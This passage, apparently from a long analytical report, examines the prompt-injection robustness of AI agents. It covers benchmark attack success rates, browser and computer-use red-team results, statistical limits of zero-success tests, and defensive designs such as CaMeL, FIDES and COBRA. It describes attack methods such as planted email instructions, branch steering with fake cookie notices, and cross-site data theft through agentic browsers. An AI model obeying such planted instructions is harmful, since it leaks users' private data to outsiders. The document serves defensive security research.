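All three models that appear in both columns did worse in September, probably because the new scenarios and attacks were harder, so only comparisons within a column show progress. The attack success rate for OpenAI's models barely fell between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then dropped by more than two thirds with GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's models fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. These gains come in steps, as they did on the image leaderboard.

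The differences between developers are larger than most of the improvements over time. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is higher than the success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 were weaker, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. By September the best competitors had narrowed the gap, but Anthropic puts most models from other companies between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards made for prompt injection, so extra filters don't explain Claude's lead. It tested competitors through their public services, which may include such safeguards, and OpenAI says its Astra result includes them.

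Like most static tests, the benchmark is limited because it reuses attacks that people devised against other models. Models attacked in the competitions tend to score worse because participants tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic left those models out of its September comparison. For the remaining models, the benchmark measures how well old attacks transfer. An attacker who targeted Fable 5.1 directly might have a success rate much higher than 1.0%.

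OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. This resembles the approach that lasted for image classifiers. In OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. The improvement was much smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt figures would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of 3.5. One likely reason is that OpenAI's test used the same kind of attacker as the training.

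A model's resistance to direct attacks, in which users try to override its instructions, is a poor guide to its security as an agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often against indirect ones, which arrive through tools and outside content. Astra's failure rates were lower but showed the same gap, at 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones.

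### Results on browsers and screens

For agents that see, the most relevant tests involve browsers, where an agent reads pages as text or as screenshots, and computer use, where it controls a whole desktop. Anthropic has published results for both, using several tests:

- In late 2025, an automated attacker combined known techniques against the Claude for Chrome browser extension, with 100 attempts per environment.
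- In the 2026 computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. Gray Swan had optimised it on those same scenarios.
- In the 2026 browser tests, professional red-teamers (people who attack systems in order to test them) supplied the attacks. Each of 129 environments in July and 110 in September got ten attempts, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

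The 2025 figures come from a post by Anthropic, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from the July and September system cards. All 2026 results are for models using extended reasoning.

| Date | Surface | Model | Attempts that succeeded | With safeguards | Scenarios broken | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Browser | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Browser | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% | – | – |
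| July 2026 | Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| July 2026 | Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July 2026 | Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July 2026 | Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| September 2026 | Browser | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| February 2026 | Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | – | 78.6% | 57.1% |
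| July 2026 | Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| July 2026 | Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| September 2026 | Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

The February percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so that test probably had the same number of scenarios as the later ones. If the attacker was also similar, the success rate per attempt in computer use fell 33-fold between early February and late July, halving about every five weeks, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 11 to 1, halving about every seven weeks. By comparison, the error of the record-holding CIFAR-10 classifiers fell after 2020 at a rate that would halve it in 9.3 years.

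The browser results don't form such a series, because the differences between them reflect changes in the tests as much as changes in the agents. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, yet its hijacking rate is about four times as high because the 2026 attacks were different and apparently stronger. The environments changed again between July and September, and the rate fell from 3.70% to 2.09% for Opus 5 and from 0.93% to 0.28% for Sonnet 5, although neither was a new model.

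Comparisons within the July test are safer, and they show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. They also show that the strongest models are not always the hardest to hijack. In the browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did best, while attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios. A model's score on one surface is also weak evidence about its resistance on another. In June, Mythos 5 had achieved what Anthropic called the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Sonnet 5 did best in the July browser test, but attackers broke 4 of its 14 computer-use scenarios, compared with one for Opus 5.

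Safeguards produced much of the progress in browsers. Anthropic's original safeguards for Claude for Chrome barely helped, lowering Opus 4.5's hijacking rate from 8.0% to 7.6%. New safeguards lowered it to 1.4%. In July, Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, cut the number of scenarios in which attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 from 81 to one. Opus 5's widely reported zero, achieved with the same safeguards, was only one scenario better, a difference that could easily be chance.

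Safeguards made less difference in computer use. The computer-use test included only probes, which inspect what the model reads, while auto mode also has a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With probes on, fewer of Shade's attempts succeeded, but it broke eight of Opus 4.8's scenarios, compared with seven without probes.

Measured attack success rates also depend on reasoning settings. Gray Swan later found that the July runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning on the Claude 5 models because a default had changed. For Opus 5 in computer use without reasoning, Anthropic had published a success rate of 0.39%, with attacks succeeding in one scenario. The corrected rate is 3.57%, with attacks succeeding in four scenarios. Reasoning seems to protect Opus 5 on a desktop, but it doesn't always help. In the July browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the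 time with reasoning and 17.8% without it.

None of these results includes a separate rate for altered images like those in *AgentHijack*. Anthropic says its classifiers look for manipulated images, hidden text and deceptive buttons, but the browser results combine attacks seen in screenshots with attacks read as page text. The results are best understood as showing progress against written instructions.

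### Repeated attempts and weak scenarios

For Opus 4.8, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, predicted more broken scenarios than Shade achieved. The same is true of Opus 5 in computer use, with p = 0.54% and k = 200:

1 − 0.9946²⁰⁰ = 66%

Shade should then have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. It broke one, or 7%. The same calculation gives too high a figure for other models and tests, all without the safeguards described above except possibly the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5:

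| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Share broken if attempts were independent | Share actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan, 2025 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use, July | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 5, browser, July | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 200 | 13% | 14% |

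The successes are concentrated in a few weak scenarios. Only Fable 5.1 fits the formula, but its two successes in 2,800 attempts are too few to show any concentration.

In July, 15 of 2,800 hijacking attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%). All 15 were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. An attacker who found that scenario would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts. A company that deploys an agent therefore needs to know whether its use resembles that scenario.

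The bunching also makes the number of scenarios matter more than the number of attempts. With one of 14 scenarios broken, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar scenarios that can be broken is 0.2% to 34%. Adding new scenarios would narrow this range, but running Shade for another 200 attempts on each existing one would hardly help.

The 13 unbroken scenarios may not be safe either. If an attack in one of them succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of failing 200 times in a row, so the test would usually miss it. If 10,000 agents read a page containing that attack, it would hijack about ten of them.

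Small differences in attack success rates need careful reading. Fable 5.1's 0.07% is lower than the 0.18% that Opus 5 scored in the September re-test, but Fable 5.1's rate reflects only two successful attacks and Opus 5's only five. Fable 5.1's two were in different scenarios and Opus 5's five were all in one, so the ranking depends on whether the attacker can try many scenarios or only one. Anthropic treats the difference as noise.

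### What zero successes can prove

With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in the July browser test succeeded. A true success rate of exactly zero would explain this, but so would a low rate and some luck. If the rate is p and attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

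For 1,290 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.23%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of all 1,290 attempts failing would be less than 5%.

But the attempts were not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in only 11 of the 129 environments, with an average of more than four successes in ten attempts in each of those 11. After several failures in one environment, another failure there adds little information. Counting each environment once is safer, and gives n = 129 and a bound of 2.3%. The September test has 110 environments, so zero successes against Fable 5.1 gives a slightly weaker bound of 2.7%.

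A bound of 2.3% is about ten times as high as the one based on attempts, and for some uses that difference is decisive. It means the data are consistent with an attacker being able to succeed in up to 23 of 1,000 different situations where an agent meets a malicious page. Testers would need about 3,000 separate environments with no successful attacks to lower the bound to 0.1%. They would need about three million to lower it to one in a million, which is more than any team could build by hand.

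The calculation also assumes that the test environments are a random sample of what the agent will face. Anthropic selected them, partly to ensure that the model always saw the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. The choice of attacks may have made the test easier. For the September test, red-teamers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models. Nobody tuned them to Fable 5.1 or auto mode, so the zero shows only that auto mode stops attacks made for an older model.

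Even with auto mode, one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in July and one against Fable 5 in September. Anthropic checked the successful September attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

A zero count doesn't measure resistance to attacks missing from the test. In August 2026, a researcher's targeted attack succeeded in 60% to 80% of a few runs on a coding configuration that had scored 0 of 720. By the formula, attacks on that configuration would succeed at most 0.4% of the time, but that limit held only for attacks like those in the test.

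Live contests can find attacks that a fixed test set lacks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently do better than automated systems at finding creative attacks, and Nasr and colleagues saw the same in their contest. Earlier Claude system cards included a bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's results, so the zero result in browsers came before outsiders had tested the model in this way.

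### What a stronger attacker found

Coding agents, which work mainly with text, provide the best evidence of how much the figures depend on the attacker. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. By July, in a 40-scenario test, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5.

For the September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It ran both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts on each. All four models used extended reasoning:

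| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios the stronger attacker broke without probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 |

Switching to the better attacker multiplied the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by 34, with no change to the model. The success rate of attacks on computer use fell by about the same factor between February and July. With probes on, fewer of the better attacker's attempts succeeded, but it still broke all 40 scenarios.

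Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Gray Swan optimised it on the scenarios used in the test, while a criminal usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as the risk to a customer, but weaker reasons to trust the earlier, lower figures, because Gray Swan had optimised the original attacker on the same scenarios too.

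Part of the result reflects the robustness of an older model rather than the newest ones. Anthropic's filters for dangerous hacking and biology requests can pass a request to an older model, and the September tests were the first to include this fallback. Under the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. The fallback probably explains why Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68%. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate did not change.

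All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by the stronger attacker went through the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the planted instructions. If these requests were independent attempts, its failure rate would be below about 0.1%. But they came from at most 40 scenarios, and counting by scenario raises that upper bound to at least 7.2%. The filter may also have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones.

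The same thing happened in browsers, where 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards came through a fallback model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made another kind of attack easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. Until it fixes this, an agent is only as hard to hijack as the weakest model that may answer for it, and results for the newest model alone will overstate the agent's resistance.

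The stronger attacker also gives a fairer comparison between models, as AutoAttack did when Croce and Hein ran it on older classifiers. By this measure, resistance has not improved steadily over time. Sonnet 5 is older than Opus 5 but had a much lower attack success rate without probes, and Fable 5.1's gain over Fable 5 came almost entirely from how the fallback worked. With probes on, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of the four models, but attackers still succeeded in 36 of its 40 scenarios.

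The fast gains in computer use may be more reliable, since Gray Swan also optimised Shade on those scenarios, but Anthropic has published no computer-use results for an attacker trained as long as the new coding one. The drop from 7.14% to 0.54% shows that Opus 5 resists an attacker that often beat its predecessor. It is unknown how much of that drop would remain against a better attacker, and the coding results suggest that it could be little.

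Models are also changing faster than the tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the re-test. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding benchmark. If Gray Swan keeps retraining the attacker and also tests each new version against older models, the results will show whether agents are improving faster than the attacks on them.

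## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A model that attackers often fool may still be safe to use if the software around it stops it from doing harm. In that case, forecasts based on model robustness are the wrong way to predict whether an agent will be safe. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They require that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Neither filters around a model nor mathematical certificates for the model itself can guarantee this.

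### How CaMeL handles a planted instruction

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted content, and another that reads untrusted content but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, builds on this proposal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains a planted instruction to forward a private message to an outsider. In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the request and a description of the tools, and writes a program such as this:

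```
emails = read_emails(topic="the project")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The rest happens without the planning model:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the emails out of the planning model's sight.
2. The reading model writes the summary. Even if it obeys the planted instruction, it can only return text.
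3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the emails.
4. Before anything goes out, a policy checks the labels. It might require that the manager has permission to read everything the summary draws on. If she doesn't, the interpreter blocks the email.

The planted instruction can't add a fourth line to the program, however it is worded, a property called control-flow integrity. But the attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the reading model report false progress.

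The labels matter most when untrusted data determines where the agent sends something. If the user had asked the agent to write to "whoever leads the project", the reading model would have had to find the address in the emails, and an attacker could have supplied a false one. The label would show that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy could block the email.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that, in tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or disabling unneeded tools, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. They extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that delegate work to each other. In these groups, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

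The remaining attacks exploit the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database, had them summarised and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and also emailed the details to an outsider. Sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels reduced the attacks' success rate to 0.0%, but also further reduced the number of tasks completed.

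Partial copies of the design may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main principle to agents that run terminal commands by adding a gate that checks each command, and found no clear drop in attack success. The result applies only to that adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and second model.

### What other designs guarantee and cost

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before the data are read. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets its planning model work one step at a time. FIDES hides a value only if showing it would expose the planning model to data that is less trusted or more confidential than what is already in its context. If the next step depends on hidden text, the reading model can give a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "Does any email request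 a meeting?" A single yes or no can't carry an instruction, although a false answer can still mislead the agent.

Policies then allow a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it, and they allow information to be sent only to people with permission to read it. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 planted attacks, while FIDES with its policies carried out none. This result mainly confirms that the software enforces its rules, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields where the benchmark places attacks. In real use, someone has to label the data correctly without knowing where attacks will appear.

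The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Area | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
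| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Part of this loss comes from the planning model's mistakes. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models won't recover the rest, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent.

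Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such losses openly. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend designing agents for narrower jobs. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | What an attacker can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Reacting to what it finds |
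| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of actions first | Change the content of a planned action, such as an email's text | Changing course |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document | Passing free text between steps |
| Dual model: the planner handles untrusted values by name only | Corrupt those values | Choosing steps by what the text says |
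| Code, then execute: the planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values in the program | Handling cases the program omits |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's prompt before the model replies | Influence the steps before the deletion | Referring back to the prompt |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special planner. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

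An email assistant has all three properties if it reads messages from strangers, has access to the whole inbox and sends replies. Its developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, remove the private data, or require a person to approve each outgoing message. Each option blocks the theft of private emails but makes the assistant less useful. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, not as complete protection, and warns that users may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule is especially hard to apply to a browser agent logged in to its user's accounts, because ordinary use gives it all three properties.

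### When the agent has to look at the screen

A policy can check an instruction to send a certain text to a certain address, but it can check little about a click, because the same click may close an advertisement or approve a payment, depending on what is under the cursor. A screen also mixes a site's own buttons with words and pictures from strangers. An agent normally looks at the result of one click before it chooses the next, but CaMeL doesn't allow its planning model to do this.

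In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with branches for many situations that might appear on screen. A second model looks at the screen and reports, for instance, whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

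The group tested the design on 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. With Claude as the model that looks at the screen, the protected agent solved 57% of them within five attempts and 28% on the first. The first-attempt rate is more relevant for a user who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded.

The attacker can't add actions to the program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on the advertisement because its program included a step for dismissing such notices. Advertisements with altered pixels also misled the agent, even when a second, independent model checked the first one's answers. Adversarial examples are therefore still a threat, though a narrower one, because fooling the model that looks at the screen can lead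 to a harmful choice but no longer gives an attacker free control of the agent.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed to exploit this weakness. The attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against the January design, compared with 67 against an agent with no such protection.

Their design, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may request and which values it may send. It checks the request that leaves the computer instead of the click that caused it. None of 199 attacks succeeded against the full system, but 174 succeeded when the group switched off the protection each was meant to test. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 both planning and looking at the screen, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks within five attempts, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the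 same model.

The security and completion figures come from different settings. For the 361 tasks, COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact. Finer limits require a description of each site's operations, which Zingrillo and colleagues call a sitemap. In one outside benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused an approved site succeeded without sitemaps, and none did with them. In such an attack, a user might ask the agent to comment on a code-hosting site where an attacker has planted an instruction to add an access key. The group's automatic tool produced complete sitemaps for 18 of 25 web tasks. COBRA had completed 11 of those 18 tasks without the added checks, and it failed only one of the 11 with them.

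COBRA also relies on a model to write the limits correctly. In a hand-checked sample of 30 cases, one set of limits was too strict and another allowed an operation that the user had not authorised. An attacker can't influence the model while it writes the limits, but can benefit if they are too loose. COBRA also can't verify a price that appears only on the screen, judge whether a comment is offensive, or control a desktop program that sends email or changes files without a web request.

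*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, software that lets the planning model see the screen but hides anything an outsider could have supplied. SA-CUA starts with the page content covered and uncovers only what fixed rules identify as trusted, so an altered image in a forum post never reaches the planning model.

Sometimes the agent needs a fact from the hidden part, such as the name of a software package that a forum post recommends. SA-CUA first uses trusted sources to work out what the answer should be, without looking at the post. It releases the name in the post only if it matches that answer. On one set of tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% and an adapted version of CaMeL completed 18.5%. No attack on SA-CUA succeeded in these tests. The user has to list trusted sites and contacts in advance, and the design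 does not protect against an attacker who takes over one of them.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested *SPIDES*, a related system for browsers, under the particularly strict assumption that the attacker chooses a model's output whenever the model reads untrusted content. A cleverer prompt injection can't change the result of such a test, whereas Gray Swan's better attacker greatly changed the measured resistance of Anthropic's models. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. However, it needs website operators to label which parts of their pages are untrusted or private, and it works from a text version of the page instead of screenshots.

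### How far products follow these designs

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another, so a malicious page can't read a bank's page that is open at the same time. An agent that can read both pages and fill in forms could copy information from the bank's page into the malicious one.

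The two researchers built test pages, some of which embedded content from a second site, and asked each agent to summarise the pages, fill in text boxes and report what it could see. The agents in Perplexity Comet, Claude for Chrome, Google's Chrome (which uses Gemini) and ChatGPT Atlas, when Atlas was in agent mode, had access to the embedded content. These four could also enter text into a page, so a successful prompt injection could bypass the same-origin policy.

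Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the data theft only on Atlas. The other three refused a simple request to do what the page said. At that point they relied on the model's judgement, which CaMeL and its successors are designed not to depend on. Claude for Chrome carried an additional risk because it could run its own code inside any page. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because they gave their agents less access, but those agents could not act on pages at all. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button.

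Some companies had begun to add limits outside the model. Google was restricting Chrome's agent to sites related to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how well the site selection would withstand malicious input. Anthropic blocked its agent from sensitive sites such as banks. The tests are ten months old and did not always show whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had declined to do it. They still show that the most capable products of early 2026 had not adopted the separation researchers proposed in 2023. Security engineers at Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion that January, after exploiting weak isolation in several agentic browsers. They compared the flaws to types of attack that web developers had spent years learning to prevent.

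### Progress in steps

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) relates isolating an agent to the older problem of confining untrusted programs, for which researchers set out formal requirements half a century ago. Browser isolation later advanced through a few large redesigns. Browsers first ran every page in one process, then gave each tab its own, and then moved towards a separate process for each site or embedded frame. Papers on the last two stages appeared in 2009 and 2019. Developers also had to rebuild some features, including the search for words on a page.

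Agent designs have advanced in a similar way. Fixing the plan in advance stopped attackers from adding actions but did little to stop branch steering. Limits on each branch then stopped branch steering in tests. The success rate for a type of attack falls to about zero as soon as a design covers it and hardly changes otherwise. A halving time for attack success, like the one for computer use in Anthropic's system cards, would therefore mean little here.

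Task completion under a given guarantee would be a better way to measure the rate of progress, but there are only two data points, and they aren't directly comparable. On 86 tasks that both groups used, Foerster's January design completed 22 and COBRA completed 36 in October. COBRA had five attempts at each task, while the earlier design appears to have had three. COBRA could also call some programs directly instead of clicking through them.

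Research has moved quickly. The two-model proposal came in April 2023, CaMeL in March 2025, its first version for computer use in January 2026 and three stronger designs in October 2026. Adoption may take longer because the strongest guarantees for web use depend on labels or sitemaps, which website owners are best placed to supply. Zingrillo and colleagues note that some owners may not want to supply them because they earn advertising revenue from human visitors.

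## Turning the rates into dates

Anyone who forecasts when agents will be safe to deploy has to say what "safe" means. One definition that a company could check is a limit on the expected number of successful hijacks in a year:

expected hijacks = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × success rate

The success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it, which is roughly what developers' tests measure.

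### How low the success rate has to be

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 encounters an attack. That makes 100 attacks a day, or 36,500 a year. If the company accepts one successful hijack a year, the attack success rate can be at most 1/36,500, or about 0.003%.

The limit changes in proportion to the number of tasks and the share that meet an attack:

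| Tasks a day | Share that meet an attack | Attacks a year | Highest success rate for one hijack a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 365 | 0.27% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 36,500 | 0.0027% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 365,000 | 0.00027% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3.65 million | 0.000027% |

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would meet an attack about every three years and, at the 0.2% rate, suffer a hijack about once in 1,400 years. That user can reasonably call the agent safe, but a company with 100,000 such users can't, because it would see 73 hijacks a year, or one every five days.

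Even at an average of one hijack a year, if hijacks happen independently, the company has a 37% chance of a year with none and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. For a 95% chance of a year with none, the attack success rate would have to be about twenty times lower, at 0.00014%.

However, hijacks may not happen independently. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction in a public web page can compromise every agent that processes the page. An average of one hijack a year could therefore mean a thousand on a single day once in a thousand years, which a bank or a hospital might find much harder to accept. The formula also counts every hijack equally, whether the agent puts the wrong product in a basket or sends out a customer's tax records. A company could set a separate limit for each kind of action, with the strictest limits on actions it can't undo.

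### Dates from the image record

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at about 90%, so 90% is a natural target for image classifiers. The leaderboard record reached 73.71% in April 2024 and had not moved by July 2026. Projections from April 2024, using the pace since October 2020, depend on what the forecaster holds constant:

- If robust accuracy keeps rising by 2.24 points a year, it reaches 90% after (90 − 73.71) / 2.24 = 7.3 years, in 2031.
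- If the error keeps halving every 9.3 years, it falls to 10% after 9.3 × log₂(26.29/10) = 13 years, in 2037.
- If researchers only scale up the methods of 2024, 90% is out of reach, since by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate even coming close takes about 10³⁰ operations.

Including the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported outside the leaderboard in early 2025 delays the first two dates by less than a year. The choice of curve changes the dates much more, especially for higher targets. The straight line reaches 99% robust accuracy in 2035 and, impossibly, passes 100% at the start of 2036. The curve with a constant halving time reaches 99% in 2068.

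The projected date also depends on the period used to calculate the rate. At the 2017–2020 pace of 6.5 points a year, the record would have reached 90% in October 2026. A forecast made in April 2024 using that pace would now be about 16 points too high.

Even 90% accuracy under attack would be far from enough for the company in the example. If every wrong answer under attack led to a hijack, a 10% error rate would mean 3,650 hijacks a year. With a 9.3-year halving time, the CIFAR-10 error would not fall to 0.003% until about 2147. That date is too pessimistic for agents, because most wrong labels would not produce the particular action an attacker wants, but it shows how much stricter the deployment limit is than any target in image research.

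### Dates from the agent record

The results for agents imply much earlier dates. According to VentureBeat, attackers broke 78.6% of the computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In July they broke one of 14, or 7.1%, against Opus 5. The rate fell elevenfold in five and a half months, equivalent to halving every 1.6 months.

Cutting the success rate from 0.2% to the limit of 0.0027% requires a 73-fold reduction, or 6.2 halvings. At 1.6 months per halving, agents would reach the limit in about 10 months, in May 2027. At the image pace of 9.3 years per halving, they would take about 58 years and reach it in 2084.

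The next table repeats the calculation from other published success rates, all for Opus 5:

| Starting point | Success rate | Halvings needed | Time at the agent pace | Time at the image pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | 6.2 | 10 months | 58 years |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.54% | 7.6 | 12 months | 71 years |
| Browser without safeguards, per attempt | 3.70% | 10.4 | 17 months | 97 years |
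| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 15.0 | 24 months | 140 years |

The starting rates differ by a factor of more than 400, but at the agent pace the resulting dates are only 14 months apart. The dates therefore depend almost entirely on whether that pace lasts.

That pace is very uncertain, even for the months it covers. Only one scenario out of 14 was broken, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. That range puts the wait from 0.2% to the limit between four months and nearly two and a half years, before allowing for any error in the February figure. In September, attackers broke two of the 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Measuring from February to September instead gives a halving time of nearly three months and a wait of about a year and a half. Much of that difference comes from one extra broken scenario.

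Progress since July is hard to judge. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it published. At the agent pace, attack success rates should have fallen by more than half in the 60 days between the two system cards. Anthropic's wording is consistent with a fall that large, but also with hardly any change.

### Why neither date is a forecast

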